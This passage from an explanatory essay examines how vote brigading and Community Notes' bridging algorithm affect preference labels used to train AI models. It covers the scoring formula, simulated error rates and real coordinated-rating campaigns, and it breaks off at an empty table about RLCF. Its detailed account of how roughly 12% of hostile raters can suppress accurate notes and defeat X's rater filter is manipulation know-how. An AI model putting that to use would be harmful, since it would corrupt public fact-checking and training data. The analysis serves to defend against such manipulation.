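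The final net scores are −16 for the correction and 18 for the warning, so a developer who uses the totals would label the warning as the chosen answer. Without the forty downvotes, the correction would have a net score of 24 and be chosen instead. Its share of upvotes was 87% before the burst and 75% afterwards, although the second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four votes. The burst therefore looks like the work of people who came to downvote the correction and then left.

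Whether this pair stays in the data depends on the dataset's other rules. The Stanford dataset's minimum score would remove it, and nobody would notice the brigade. The Anthropic team's rule would keep the pair, with the correction marked as the less preferred answer.

Reversing the label would be risky, even though the correction is right and seems to have won the honest vote, because the developer has only inferred that the burst was organised. If the forty voters had been the newsletter's rheumatologists downvoting the warning, the same procedure would have deleted their votes and could have made the warning the winner. Subtracting the burst also doesn't show how the vote would have gone without it, because people who arrived after 21:40 saw the correction with a negative score, perhaps far down the page, and this may have affected their votes.

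A safer procedure is to work out which answer in a pair wins, first with the suspected votes and then without them. The pair can stay in the training data if the winner is the same both times. If the winner changes, the developer leaves the pair out and saves it in a separate file with both sets of scores and the reason for suspicion. Specialists can then judge the answers without seeing the votes. If they find that only one answer is accurate, the pair can return with their label, which the developer should record as a specialist's judgement rather than the community's preference.

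Without that review, excluding pairs still gives a brigade part of what it wants, because the correction disappears from the training data. The developer should count the excluded pairs by topic. If the filter removes 2% of all pairs but 30% of those about vaccines, the remaining data will contain much less of the argument about vaccines, whether or not the bursts were organised. The specialists should then review the vaccine pairs first.

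## Scoring notes by agreement across opposing groups

A brigade succeeds because a net score weights every vote equally, so the side with more voters wins. Bridging reduces that advantage by scoring a note well only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Forty more ratings from like-minded people add little.

A dataset builder can use bridging instead of total approval to decide which of two answers to label as better. Whether this helps accurate minority answers depends on who the minority is. Bridging needs individual ratings, which X publishes and Reddit does not. X also publishes its scoring code, so outsiders can check how the method works.

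*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and was written at Twitter, when the programme was still called Birdwatch. An earlier version recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, so if 85% of raters belonged to one political camp, that camp could publish a note that everyone else rejected. The designers wanted to avoid this. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, one of the designers, recalls that they saw COVID-19 as a good test because they wanted people who normally disagree to find the same note helpful.

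### How the model separates helpfulness from viewpoint

The ratings form a large table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A cell contains 1 for a helpful rating, 0 for not helpful and 0.5 for somewhat helpful, an option that Twitter added during the pilot. Most cells are empty, since few people rate any given note. The model predicts each rating with this formula:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

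Here r is the predicted rating that rater u gives to note n. The other terms are:

- μ, the general tendency of all raters to rate notes helpful
- i_u, the leniency of this rater, which is high for someone who approves of most notes
- i_n, the note intercept, which is the approval that viewpoints and leniency do not explain
- f_u and f_n, the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note

The model multiplies the note's viewpoint factor by the rater's. If a note has a factor of 0.5, the product adds 0.5 to the predicted rating from a rater at +1 and subtracts 0.5 for a rater at −1. Because the model already predicts that people will approve of notes from their own side, this approval doesn't raise a note's score. The score rises when people on the other side rate the note higher than the model would otherwise predict.

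Nobody tells the program which raters are on the left or the right. It works out the factors from the ratings alone, by a method called matrix factorisation, and people who tend to rate the same notes the same way end up with similar factors. The program looks for the values that make this total as small as possible:

sum over all ratings of [(actual rating − r)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)]

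The first part measures how far off the predictions are. The other two penalize large values, which makes the program less likely to produce extreme estimates from a few ratings. The average note in the pilot had only ten ratings.

The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoint factors. An intercept of 0.4 adds a penalty of 0.024, whereas a factor of 0.4 adds 0.0048. The program therefore attributes a note's approval to viewpoint where it can, and assigns a high intercept only when viewpoint can't explain the approval. Wojcik and colleagues chose this deliberately because they considered it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one. They accepted that some good notes would never appear as a result.

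They also gave each rater and note only one viewpoint factor. Adding a second only slightly reduced the error on ratings held back for testing, from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more factors as the programme grew, but Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the algorithm still used one. The model can therefore represent one main line of disagreement, but can't separately represent a dispute that divides raters differently, such as one between doctors and everyone else.

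### From score to publication

In the 2022 version, a note was rated helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. According to Truong and colleagues, the basic rule in the later code requires an intercept above 0.4 and also a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5. A note can therefore miss helpful status for being too one-sided, even if its intercept is high enough.

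Before calculating the final scores, the program also removes some raters. It fits the model once to give each note a provisional status, then checks how often each person's early ratings matched those statuses. In the 2022 version, only the first five ratings of a note counted for this check, and only if they came within 48 hours of its creation. This kept people from improving their record by copying a result they could already see. The program excluded anyone who matched less than 66% of the time and fitted the model again without them.

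People who had written notes also needed at least five provisionally helpful notes for every unhelpful one, and an average intercept of at least 0.05 across their notes. Together the filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. Twitter later widened the check on raters to include any rating made before a note first received a status.

Like the voting-history test proposed for Chatbot Arena, this filter can exclude a well-informed doctor who disagrees with popular misconceptions. If a doctor has twelve ratings that count and fewer than eight match the notes' provisional statuses, the doctor loses all influence on the final scores, including on notes where the doctor and the majority agree.

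X has since added other rules. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined the code as of August 2026 and found two rules that can give a note helpful status. Both apply only to notes that call a post potentially misleading. Contributors can also write notes defending a post as accurate. According to X's current guide, these can't appear publicly, however well they score, but X plans to allow them eventually.

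In March 2022, X stopped giving any status to notes defending a post, explaining that raters often marked them as unnecessary. Later that year it began giving them statuses again, but excluded "helpful". Wack and Warren found little support for X's explanation in the 2022 ratings. Raters marked the note as unnecessary in 11% of their "not helpful" ratings of notes defending a post, compared with 49% for notes calling a post misleading.

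This rule matters for training data because notes defending a post make up 19.6% of the 3.1 million notes in the public release. Some of them defend an accurate claim that many readers doubt, and a dataset builder may want to keep those. Wack and Warren also studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to fact-check. On these posts, 61% of the ratings given to notes defending the post were "helpful", compared with 50% for notes calling it misleading. A developer who used published status as the label would have no positive examples of a note confirming a true claim. The intercept is a better starting point for these notes, since X calculates it for them too.

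### Three notes and two camps

To see what bridging changes, suppose 100 people rate three notes. Camp A has 80 raters, all with a viewpoint factor of +1, and camp B has 20, all with a factor of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone's leniency is zero, there are no penalties, and μ is 0.17.

Everyone in camp A approves of note 1, and nobody in camp B does. Sixty percent of each camp approves of note 2. Everyone in camp B approves of note 3, but only 10% of camp A does.

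For each note, the model has to match the approval rate in both camps:

approval in A = 0.17 + i_n + f_n

approval in B = 0.17 + i_n − f_n

Adding the two equations removes the viewpoint factor, and subtracting them removes the intercept:

i_n = (approval in A + approval in B) / 2 − 0.17

f_n = (approval in A − approval in B) / 2

| | Approval in A (80 raters) | Approval in B (20 raters) | Average approval | Viewpoint factor | Note intercept | Published? |
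|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 | No |
| Note 2 | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Note 3 | 10% | 100% | 0.28 | −0.45 | 0.38 | No |

Note 1 has the highest average approval but the lowest intercept. The formula for the intercept does not include the sizes of the camps, so the larger camp gains no advantage from its size, and the result would be the same if camp A had 8,000 members.

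Scoring by the intercept also reverses the order of notes 1 and 3. A developer who made a preference pair from average approval would label note 1 as better, by 0.80 to 0.28. Using the intercept, the developer would label note 3 as better, by 0.38 to 0.33. If note 3 is an accurate correction that the larger camp dislikes, bridging has fixed the label.

But X still wouldn't publish note 3. Under these assumptions, a note that one whole camp supports also needs support from more than 14% of the other. Note 3 has eight supporters in camp A and needs twelve, so four people out of 100 can decide whether it is published. An accurate note therefore fails if almost everyone in one camp rejects it.

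The formula doesn't measure accuracy, so the scores in the example would be the same if note 2 were false. Suppose 70% of each camp believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A note repeating this myth would have an intercept of 0.53 and appear publicly, while a note correcting it, supported by the other 30% of each camp, would have an intercept of 0.13 and stay hidden. The people who know the answer are a minority in both camps, so bridging helps them no more than a simple vote would.

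In a forum dataset, bridging can help a political minority whose accurate answers lose because the other side has more voters. It does little for specialists whose opponents come from every political group, and that problem is probably more common on questions about medicine, cooking or programming.

### The wider idea of bridging

Community Notes is one application of a broader proposal for systems that reward content both sides appreciate. Wojcik and colleagues trace interest in these systems to research finding that simply showing people opposing views can increase polarisation. The name "bridging-based ranking" comes from a 2022 paper by Aviv Ovadya, which gives the Birdwatch algorithm as an example.

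Ovadya and Luke Thorburn developed the idea further in *Bridging Systems* (2023). They define bridging systems as those that increase understanding and trust across divides. Examples include social media rankings, online consultations and discussions led by a human facilitator. These systems are meant to help people who disagree cooperate or argue productively. Accuracy may improve as a result, but the definition doesn't require it.

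Polis, a tool for public consultation, measures agreement differently. Participants vote on short statements, and the software sorts them into groups with similar voting patterns. It then highlights statements with high group-informed consensus, which it calculates by multiplying the shares of each group that agree. If the two camps in the example were Polis groups, the scores would be roughly:

Note 1: 1.0 × 0 = 0

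Note 2: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Note 3: 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10

These figures leave out a small adjustment that Polis makes for groups with few votes. They rank the notes in the same order as the intercepts do, but multiplying approval rates gives a lower score when support is uneven. A note with 100% approval in one camp and 20% in the other has the same intercept as note 2, 0.43, and would pass the Community Notes rule. Its Polis score would be 0.20, compared with 0.36 for note 2.

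Polis has to set the number of groups and assign each participant to one. The Community Notes model instead places everyone on a continuous scale, so someone near the middle doesn't have to be assigned to either group. With either method, a developer should check what the groups disagree about before treating agreement between them as a sign of quality.

### How good the published notes are

The most encouraging accuracy figure is 97%, from the 2024 JAMA study of COVID-19 vaccine notes mentioned earlier. This is good evidence that cross-group approval can select accurate notes even on a politically charged subject, but the study covers only one topic.

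Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes improve people's understanding. In April 2022 they showed Twitter users potentially misleading posts, some with a note and some without, and asked whether the users agreed with the post's main claim. Those who saw a note that the algorithm had selected were about 26% less likely to agree. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

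An earlier survey, in December 2021, compared bridging with the old 84% rule. Notes chosen by bridging reduced agreement with the post by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Democrats rated the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes from the simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. The team used this survey to choose its algorithm from several candidates, so the 41% may partly reflect luck. The smaller effect in April is a safer estimate, although that survey also included some notes that scored slightly too low for publication.

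Evidence from a wider range of topics is less favorable to the notes. Wack and Warren compared published notes with Grok's labels for posts that users had asked it about. Notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts Grok labeled false and 1.6% of those it labeled true. On these figures, about a fifth of the posts with a note were ones Grok labeled true.

That doesn't mean a fifth of the notes were wrong, because more than a third of the notes on supposedly accurate posts added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. Grok also makes mistakes, and another AI system that checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with about 80% of the "false" ones and 84% of the "true" ones. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that the 97% figure applies to every subject.

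Some published notes don't correct anything. Meta, whose programme uses the same core algorithm, published an average of 240 notes a day before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 of them and found that roughly a quarter concerned US politics. Many of the notes gave unnecessary context or opinions. People on both sides can find an opinion helpful, so a developer who wants examples of factual correction would have to filter these notes out. Meta's public data also leaves out notes that failed, so a developer can't use those as the losing answers in preference pairs.

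### How few notes appear, and how late

Every study finds that most notes never appear, but the share depends on what the researchers counted. In Wack and Warren's data, 267,538 of 3,133,544 notes, or 8.5%, had helpful status in October 2026. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) instead counted notes that had ever appeared, which were 10.0% of the 437,396 written up to mid-2024. Of the notes that appeared, 30.2% later lost their status as new ratings came in, so only 7.0% of all notes appeared and stayed up. Notes on health and politics were more likely than others to disappear.

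Health notes are no more likely to appear. *Better with Experience* (2026) found that 10.1% of them were ultimately rated helpful. Truong and colleagues cite a share of about 6% at Meta in 2025.

Many of the unpublished notes are presumably bad, so these percentages don't measure how many accurate notes the system loses. A closer measure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation. Its report *How X's Community Notes System Falls Short on Misleading Election Claims* (2024) examined misleading posts about the 2024 US election that had accurate notes. According to Truong and colleagues, 74% of these posts never showed users an accurate note, but Mohammadi and colleagues describe the 74% as a share of the notes. These shares can differ because one post can attract several accurate notes. The share of posts is the better measure of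 what readers saw.

Disagreement among raters is only one reason that false posts go uncorrected. Wack and Warren found that only 25% of the posts Grok judged false had any note calling them misleading, and 27.5% of those posts showed one publicly. Most of the uncorrected posts therefore lacked a correction because nobody had written one, and changing the scoring formula would not help with that.

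Notes reduce the spread of a post once they appear. In an experiment, Wojcik and colleagues randomly showed notes to some Twitter users and not to others. Those who could see the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Renault and colleagues that found a larger effect, a drop of nearly 50% in reposts. The two results measure different things, since the experiment compared people who saw the same post with and without a note, while the 2024 study followed posts after a note was attached.

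The delay before a note appears greatly reduces its benefit. Renault and colleagues found that notes took 15 hours to appear on average, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note halves the remaining spread, it prevents only about 10% of the total. A 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, covered more than 2.2 million posts and found even longer delays. So did ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, when it examined false claims about two hurricanes in 2024.

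| What the researchers measured | Delay |
|---|---|
| Average time until a note appeared (Renault and colleagues) | 15 hours |
| Average time until a note appeared (Zhang and colleagues) | 24 hours |
| Average for published notes, from an earlier study cited by Truong and colleagues | 26 hours |
| Average for false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton (ISD) | 46 hours |
| Median time from the first question to Grok until a note appeared (Wack and Warren) | 7.3 hours |

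The last figure is lower partly because it is a median, which a few very slow notes can't raise much, and because it measures time from when somebody questions the post. In the hurricane study, only 10% of the sampled false claims ever showed a note.

The delay matters less for training data than for readers, because a developer can wait for the ratings to settle. But a note's status may still change after the developer collects it. It would be sensible to record when each note gained or lost helpful status, and to treat the labels of notes that changed status as less certain.

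### The Los Angeles mayoral primary

Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that a system requiring agreement between opposing camps might fail on the most divisive subjects and, in an extreme case, might work well only on trivial ones. At the time, they were seeing good notes on contentious political and health topics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, later found that accurate notes on more polarising subjects were less likely to receive helpful status.

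The system can fail completely, as it did with a false rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026. On the night after the vote, an automated results feed from the Associated Press added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates. A minute later it added the votes for another group, which included the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Somebody took a screenshot during that minute, and posts spread claiming that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes and that the election was rigged.

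The claim was easy to check because the county had published the results. Across the two updates, Pratt received 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. The federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, a Trump administration appointee, reviewed the records and said the claim was false. Poynter also fact-checked the rumour and traced it to the delay in the feed.

*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026), by the researcher Renée DiResta, examined 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together, the posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes, some of them written by AI systems, correctly explained that the claim was false, and eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 had received helpful status by 10 June. In October, DiResta confirmed in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that no note had received that status.

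DiResta used a tool that distinguishes notes with too few ratings from notes on which raters are deadlocked, and it classified nearly all of the accurate notes as deadlocked. DiResta concludes that when one political side is determined to believe a claim, it can veto any correction by refusing to approve it. These notes would resemble note 3 or note 1 in the invented example, depending on which camp had more raters.

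This explanation is plausible, but a note's status doesn't show who rejected it. The public ratings would allow a more direct test. If the notes' viewpoint factors are far from zero, one camp approved of them and the other didn't. If the factors are close to zero and the intercepts are still low, raters on both sides were unconvinced, perhaps because of the notes' wording or sources. A single case that drew attention because it went wrong also can't show how often accurate political notes fail. The hundreds of political notes that Meta published before the midterms show that opposing camps can agree on at least some political claims.

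A dataset that used unpublished notes as rejected answers would have treated the 51 corrections and the eight notes supporting the rumour alike.

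## How cross-group scores fail under biased or coordinated raters

The blocked corrections in Los Angeles are a single case. Measuring how often bridging blocks good notes requires knowing which notes are truly helpful, which is unknown for nearly all of the 3.1 million notes on X. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated both the notes and the raters. They gave each simulated note a true level of helpfulness, generated ratings from it, ran X's published code on the ratings, and counted the wrong decisions.

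### Four error rates

Each simulated note has a true intercept and viewpoint, and each rater has a true leniency and viewpoint. A rater's chance of calling a note helpful depends on the same sum that X's model uses to predict ratings, with some random noise. The data therefore fit the algorithm's assumptions, which makes the test lenient.

The main datasets have 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1,839,726 ratings, or about 92 ratings per note. Truong and colleagues copied the uneven spread of ratings in X's June 2025 data, where some notes and raters have far more ratings than others. They also adjusted the simulation until its mix of verdicts matched X's, with 59.6% helpful, 37.4% not helpful and the rest somewhat helpful.

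A note counts as truly helpful if its true intercept and viewpoint meet X's basic rule for publication. An invented set of 1,000 notes shows how the paper's four error rates differ:

| | Published | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly helpful | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not truly helpful | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

- Suppression rate, the share of truly helpful notes that fail to appear: 80/200 = 40%
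- Pollution rate, the share of published notes that are not truly helpful: 40/160 = 25%
- Infiltration rate, the share of unhelpful notes that appear: 40/800 = 5%
- Waste rate, the share of unpublished notes that are truly helpful: 80/840 = 9.5%

The same 80 notes make up 40% of the helpful notes but less than 10% of the unpublished ones. A developer who used unpublished notes as rejected answers might check a sample, find that nine in ten deserved rejection, and not realise that 40% of the helpful notes were among the rejected answers.

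### Honest raters and sparse ratings

The algorithm makes few errors when everyone rates every note. With 2,000 notes and 2,000 raters, the suppression rate was 1.3% and the pollution rate was 7.0%. In the main datasets, as on X, each person rates only a small fraction of the notes, and fewer than 1% of the possible ratings exist.

Suppression was far higher there, even though every rater was honest. The paper's results section reports suppression consistently above 40% in all conditions with honest raters, but its discussion gives 30% to 40% for the baseline, which has no polarisation and no tendency to choose notes from one side. The main text and the supplement also give different spreads of viewpoints for the baseline, 0.25 and 0.5, so anyone repeating the experiment should try both. The test in which every rater rated every note used notes with a narrower range of helpfulness, so sparse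 ratings may not explain the whole difference in suppression.

Part of the explanation is probably the penalty on large scores. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain that X's program applies the same total penalty to a note however many ratings it has. For a note whose raters are evenly balanced between viewpoints, their equations reduce to:

estimated intercept = average unexplained approval × N / (N + 0.15 × M)

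Here N is the number of ratings on the note, M is the average number of ratings per note in the dataset, and unexplained approval is what remains after subtracting the general tendency and the raters' leniency. Suppose M is 92 and two notes have the same unexplained approval, 0.60. The note with 92 ratings gets an intercept of 0.52 and passes, while the note with ten ratings gets 0.25 and doesn't.

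Suppression rose above 80% when raters varied widely in leniency. With few ratings, it is hard to tell whether a low rating reflects a strict rater or a poor note.

Polarised notes mainly affected pollution (the share of published notes that are unhelpful), which reached almost 80% when notes fell into two distant camps. These unhelpful notes aren't necessarily false, because the study also counts a note as unhelpful if it is too one-sided, even if its true intercept is high. Few notes in a polarised set count as helpful. If only 50 out of 1,000 do, and the program publishes half of them and 10% of the rest, 95 of the 120 published notes will be unhelpful, a pollution rate of 79%.

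Both error rates also rose when raters mostly chose notes from their own side and fell when they mostly chose notes from the other side, as one would expect from bridging. Truong and colleagues mention evidence that real raters tend to pick notes that don't match their politics, so X may be closer to the better case, though suppression stayed high even in that case.

Notes published by mistake had usually come close to deserving publication. In the baseline, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those a perfect program would have published.

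### When some raters are hostile

Truong and colleagues then made some raters hostile. These raters judge unhelpful notes honestly but reverse their verdicts on helpful ones. In one version, they act independently and oppose every helpful note. In the other, they coordinate and oppose only helpful notes from one side.

| What hostile raters do | Their share of all raters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose every helpful note, every time | About 12% | No truly helpful notes appear |
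| Oppose every helpful note, about 70% of the time | More than 20% | No truly helpful notes appear |
| Oppose one side's helpful notes, every time | About 20% | None of that side's truly helpful notes appear |
| The same, with the worst combination of polarisation and rating habits | 5% | 90% of that side's truly helpful notes fail to appear |

In the one-sided version, the program published about 20% of the targeted notes when there were no hostile raters and about 1% when they made up more than 20% of raters. The rate for the other side's notes rose slightly. To a reader, the system would still appear to work, but it would publish corrections of almost only one side.

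The errors also became more serious. When 25% of raters were hostile, the targeted notes that appeared were 55% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared, compared with 8% less helpful for the other side.

One-sided suppression became easier when the honest raters were polarised. It also became easier when raters chose which notes to rate by side in any way. Choosing notes from the opposing side reduced errors when all raters were honest, but it made the system more vulnerable to hostile raters.

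### Why the rater filter stops working

X's rater filter excludes people from the second round of scoring if their ratings match the provisional results less than 66% of the time. According to Community Notes' *Contributor Scores*, raters must also have made at least ten ratings to be included. But hostile raters help decide the provisional results, which weakens the filter.

The simulation sets the general tendency at 0.17 and average leniency at 0.25, so a note needs more than 82% approval for an intercept above 0.40, ignoring penalties and viewpoints. If 93% of honest raters approve of a note and hostile raters always reject it, the note falls short once hostile raters make up about 12% of all raters.

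1. If 10% of raters are hostile, overall approval is about 84%. The provisional intercept is 0.42, so the note is provisionally helpful.
2. Each hostile rating now conflicts with the provisional result. After enough such conflicts, the hostile raters fall below 66% and the program drops them.
3. The second round uses only honest ratings, and the intercept rises to 0.51.
4. If 12% of raters are hostile, overall approval is just under 82% and the provisional intercept is 0.398. The note is no longer provisionally helpful.
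5. The hostile ratings no longer conflict with a helpful result. Hostile raters also judge bad notes honestly, which gives them a good record elsewhere, so they stay in the second round and the note fails again.

A two-percentage-point difference therefore determines whether the filter removes nearly all the hostile raters or hardly any. The 93% figure is invented. It puts the tipping point close to the one in the simulation, where the filter stopped working at about 12%.

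Truong and colleagues use this failure to explain the collapse, but their supplement suggests it is only a partial explanation. Error rates hardly changed when they switched the filter off. Hostile ratings lower a note's score directly, and the filter seems to give little protection even when it catches the people responsible. When raters coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

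### What the simulation leaves out

The percentages depend on invented rater behaviour, and some are based on few runs. The 12% figure comes from one run per combination of settings, whereas the main results for coordinated raters average 100 runs. A larger dataset would probably not change the results much, since error rates were similar with up to 100,000 notes.

The simulation also spreads hostile raters at random across all the notes. It doesn't test a group that concentrates on the few notes it cares about, which is probably the more realistic case. On a note with 92 ratings, such a group would need about 18 people to supply 20% of the ratings. By Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues' count, 12% of active contributors would be roughly 73,000 people, and it's hard to imagine a group that size opposing every good note.

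Real raters disagree along more than one line, but the simulation, like X's model, has a single viewpoint dimension. Truong and colleagues say this favours the algorithm, which should at least pass such a basic test. Adding dimensions might not help. Selvam and colleagues warn that the program could then reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or a certain writing style.

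Truong and colleagues describe testing X's core model, basic publication rule and rater filter. Their most important omission may be the rest of X's system. Selvam and colleagues list further safeguards, most of which exist to stop bad notes from appearing. The last column gives each safeguard's likely effect on a good note that hostile raters have marked down.

| Safeguard | What it does | Could it rescue the note? |
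|---|---|---|
| Correlated rater detection | Looks for accounts with abnormal shared rating patterns, and can drop their ratings | Possibly |
| Rater engagement intercept | Rescores notes without the most active 0.1% of raters, and holds back notes that then score too low | No |
| Net helpful minimums | Requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale | No |
| Population sample filtering | Rescores notes using only ratings that X asked contributors for, and blocks helpful status if the score differs too much | No |
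| Tag outlier filtering | Raises the required intercept to 0.5 if a note attracts many critical tags | No, and it may count against the note |
| Status inertia | In some cases, lets a published note keep its status until its intercept falls below 0.39 | Only if the note has already appeared and the drop is tiny |

Even the detection of coordinated raters seems to focus on false approval. *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (BetaNews, 2025) reports that X extended this detection in May 2025. Social Media Today quotes X saying that the program stops anomalous ratings from helping notes achieve helpful status. That would stop a group from publishing its own note, but it is less clear how much it protects a note the group wants to hide.

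The simulated pollution rates may therefore be too high for the current system, but the suppression rates are less likely to be. Safeguards that hold back doubtful notes could even increase suppression, because some of those notes will be good.

The closest thing to a reply from X is the paper by Selvam and colleagues, four of whose seven authors work on Community Notes. They describe the study by Truong and colleagues as complementary and don't dispute its error rates. They also found, in simulations on real data, that a small coordinated group could create a false appearance of cross-group agreement in the core model. Fewer than ten extra ratings could lift as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold, and a handful could push many published notes below it.

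Selvam and colleagues caution that these figures don't account for the other safeguards or the extra ratings a note receives once it is visible. X introduced population sample filtering in response to their work, before they published it. The filtering should make false agreement harder to produce, but it doesn't address suppression (see table).

### Partisan ratings on the real platform

Studies of real ratings can show whether raters behave in the ways that caused trouble in the simulation, though they can't measure true helpfulness on this scale. A 2022 study by Allen, Martel and Rand, cited by Chuai and colleagues, found that contributors were more likely to rate a note unhelpful if its author was on the other political side.

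Publishing a note seems to intensify this. Chuai and colleagues examined ratings in the four hours before and after a note first appeared. They classified raters as similar or dissimilar to the note's author by how the two had rated the same notes in the past. Once a note appeared, similar raters rated it more favourably and dissimilar raters less favourably. Both changes were larger for notes that later lost their helpful status. The number of ratings also rose by 90% for those notes, compared with 17% for notes that kept their status.

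Dissimilar raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period. When Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without them, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose more than those of notes that had stayed up. This shows that a small group of opponents can affect a note's score, but not that they were wrong, since removing a note's critics will usually raise its score whatever their reasons. Chuai and colleagues think political motives are the more likely explanation, partly because dissimilar raters also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish individual bias from coordination with their data.

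Good notes on divisive subjects can fail even when no hostile group is involved. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings alongside data on political ideology in 13 countries. They attribute the shortage of notes on polarising posts to the design of Community Notes.

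The way X judges its raters may also discourage disagreement. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened after X began scoring raters in September 2022 by whether they agreed with a note's eventual status. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between how they rated a note and how well its viewpoint matched theirs fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

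These patterns suggest that people may have begun to rate as they expected the majority to rate. But other explanations are possible, because Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and the platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the time of the scoring change. If raters did follow the expected majority, the public data contain less disagreement than they felt, and a developer can't recover the missing disagreement by adjusting the scores.

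Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are, given their usual leniency and viewpoint. A doctor who consistently rejects popular medical myths could keep some influence if the model captured the pattern. Their method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. But the method wouldn't necessarily stop hostile raters, because someone who always rejects one side's notes is also predictable.

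### Evidence of coordination

The best-documented case of coordination comes from the 2024 British general election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. The five marked down 97% of the corrective notes on these posts. They also wrote notes saying the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

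Indicator found that an unusually high share of the targeted notes lost their helpful status. It couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and it reported that their arguments were sometimes right and their efforts sometimes failed. Five people can plausibly tip a close result. If a note has 60 ratings and 80% approval, five more rejections reduce its approval to 74%. But notes on election posts also attract plenty of sincere opposition, so the five accounts may not have caused every loss.

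Other groups have organised in public. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes how the operator of Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked subscribers to mark down a note on one of the channel's X posts. The note had gained helpful status about three hours after its author proposed it, and lost it about a day later. The reporters found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another, but didn't show how many subscribers could rate notes or did. About 30% of published notes disappear anyway.

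Both sides of politics have been accused of coordinated rating. *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024), from the conservative American outlet The Federalist, reports that a user of a Harris campaign chat server described blocking unwelcome notes as a goal for volunteers. This is evidence of one person's stated aim, but it doesn't establish that volunteers changed any note's status.

### A warning sign

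Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the share of one group's notes that the program publishes, like the one in their simulation. A developer could calculate each group's monthly share from X's public data before using published status as a label.

Deciding which notes belong to which group is difficult because X's own estimate of each note's viewpoint comes from the same ratings that hostile raters have distorted. Once hostile raters exceeded about 15% of all raters in the simulation, the estimates of how one-sided each note was became much less accurate. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend an outside method of classifying notes. In the British case, a developer could group notes by the party of the politician whose post they correct, which doesn't depend on ratings.

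A fall can also have innocent causes, such as a change in X's rules or a run of weak notes from one side, so someone would need to read a sample of the newly failing notes. The sign also works only for large-scale suppression. Notes on 84 posts would barely change the rate for all British political notes, so the developer would also need to calculate it for individual politicians and subjects. Those rates would vary much more by chance because each would be based on few notes.

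## Training a model on cross-group ratings

A developer can also use cross-group scores to train a model that writes notes. The model then learns to avoid notes that raters would probably block, including accurate ones, so some corrections may never reach a vote.

### Predicting how each group would rate a note

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which people and language models both write notes but only people rate them. The ratings would also train the models to write better notes. Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes, call this reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

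Instead of a small group of paid labellers, RLCF would draw on the whole community's ratings, in three steps:

1. A reward model reads a draft note and predicts how several types of rater would judge it.
2. A program combines these predictions into the expected note intercept, the approval that viewpoints and leniency don't explain.
3. Training makes drafts with a high expected intercept more likely.

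Predicting each group's rating of a draft separately keeps information that a net score loses, because the developer can see which groups would probably reject the draft. The developer then combines these predictions into one number, and training favours drafts that score even slightly higher.

Suppose a model writes two drafts about a false election claim, a blunt one that explains that the claim is false and a mild one that says only that officials dispute it. Under the simplified formula from the three-note example, each draft's intercept is the two camps' average approval minus 0.17.

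| Draft | Predicted approval in camp A | Predicted approval in camp B | Expected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
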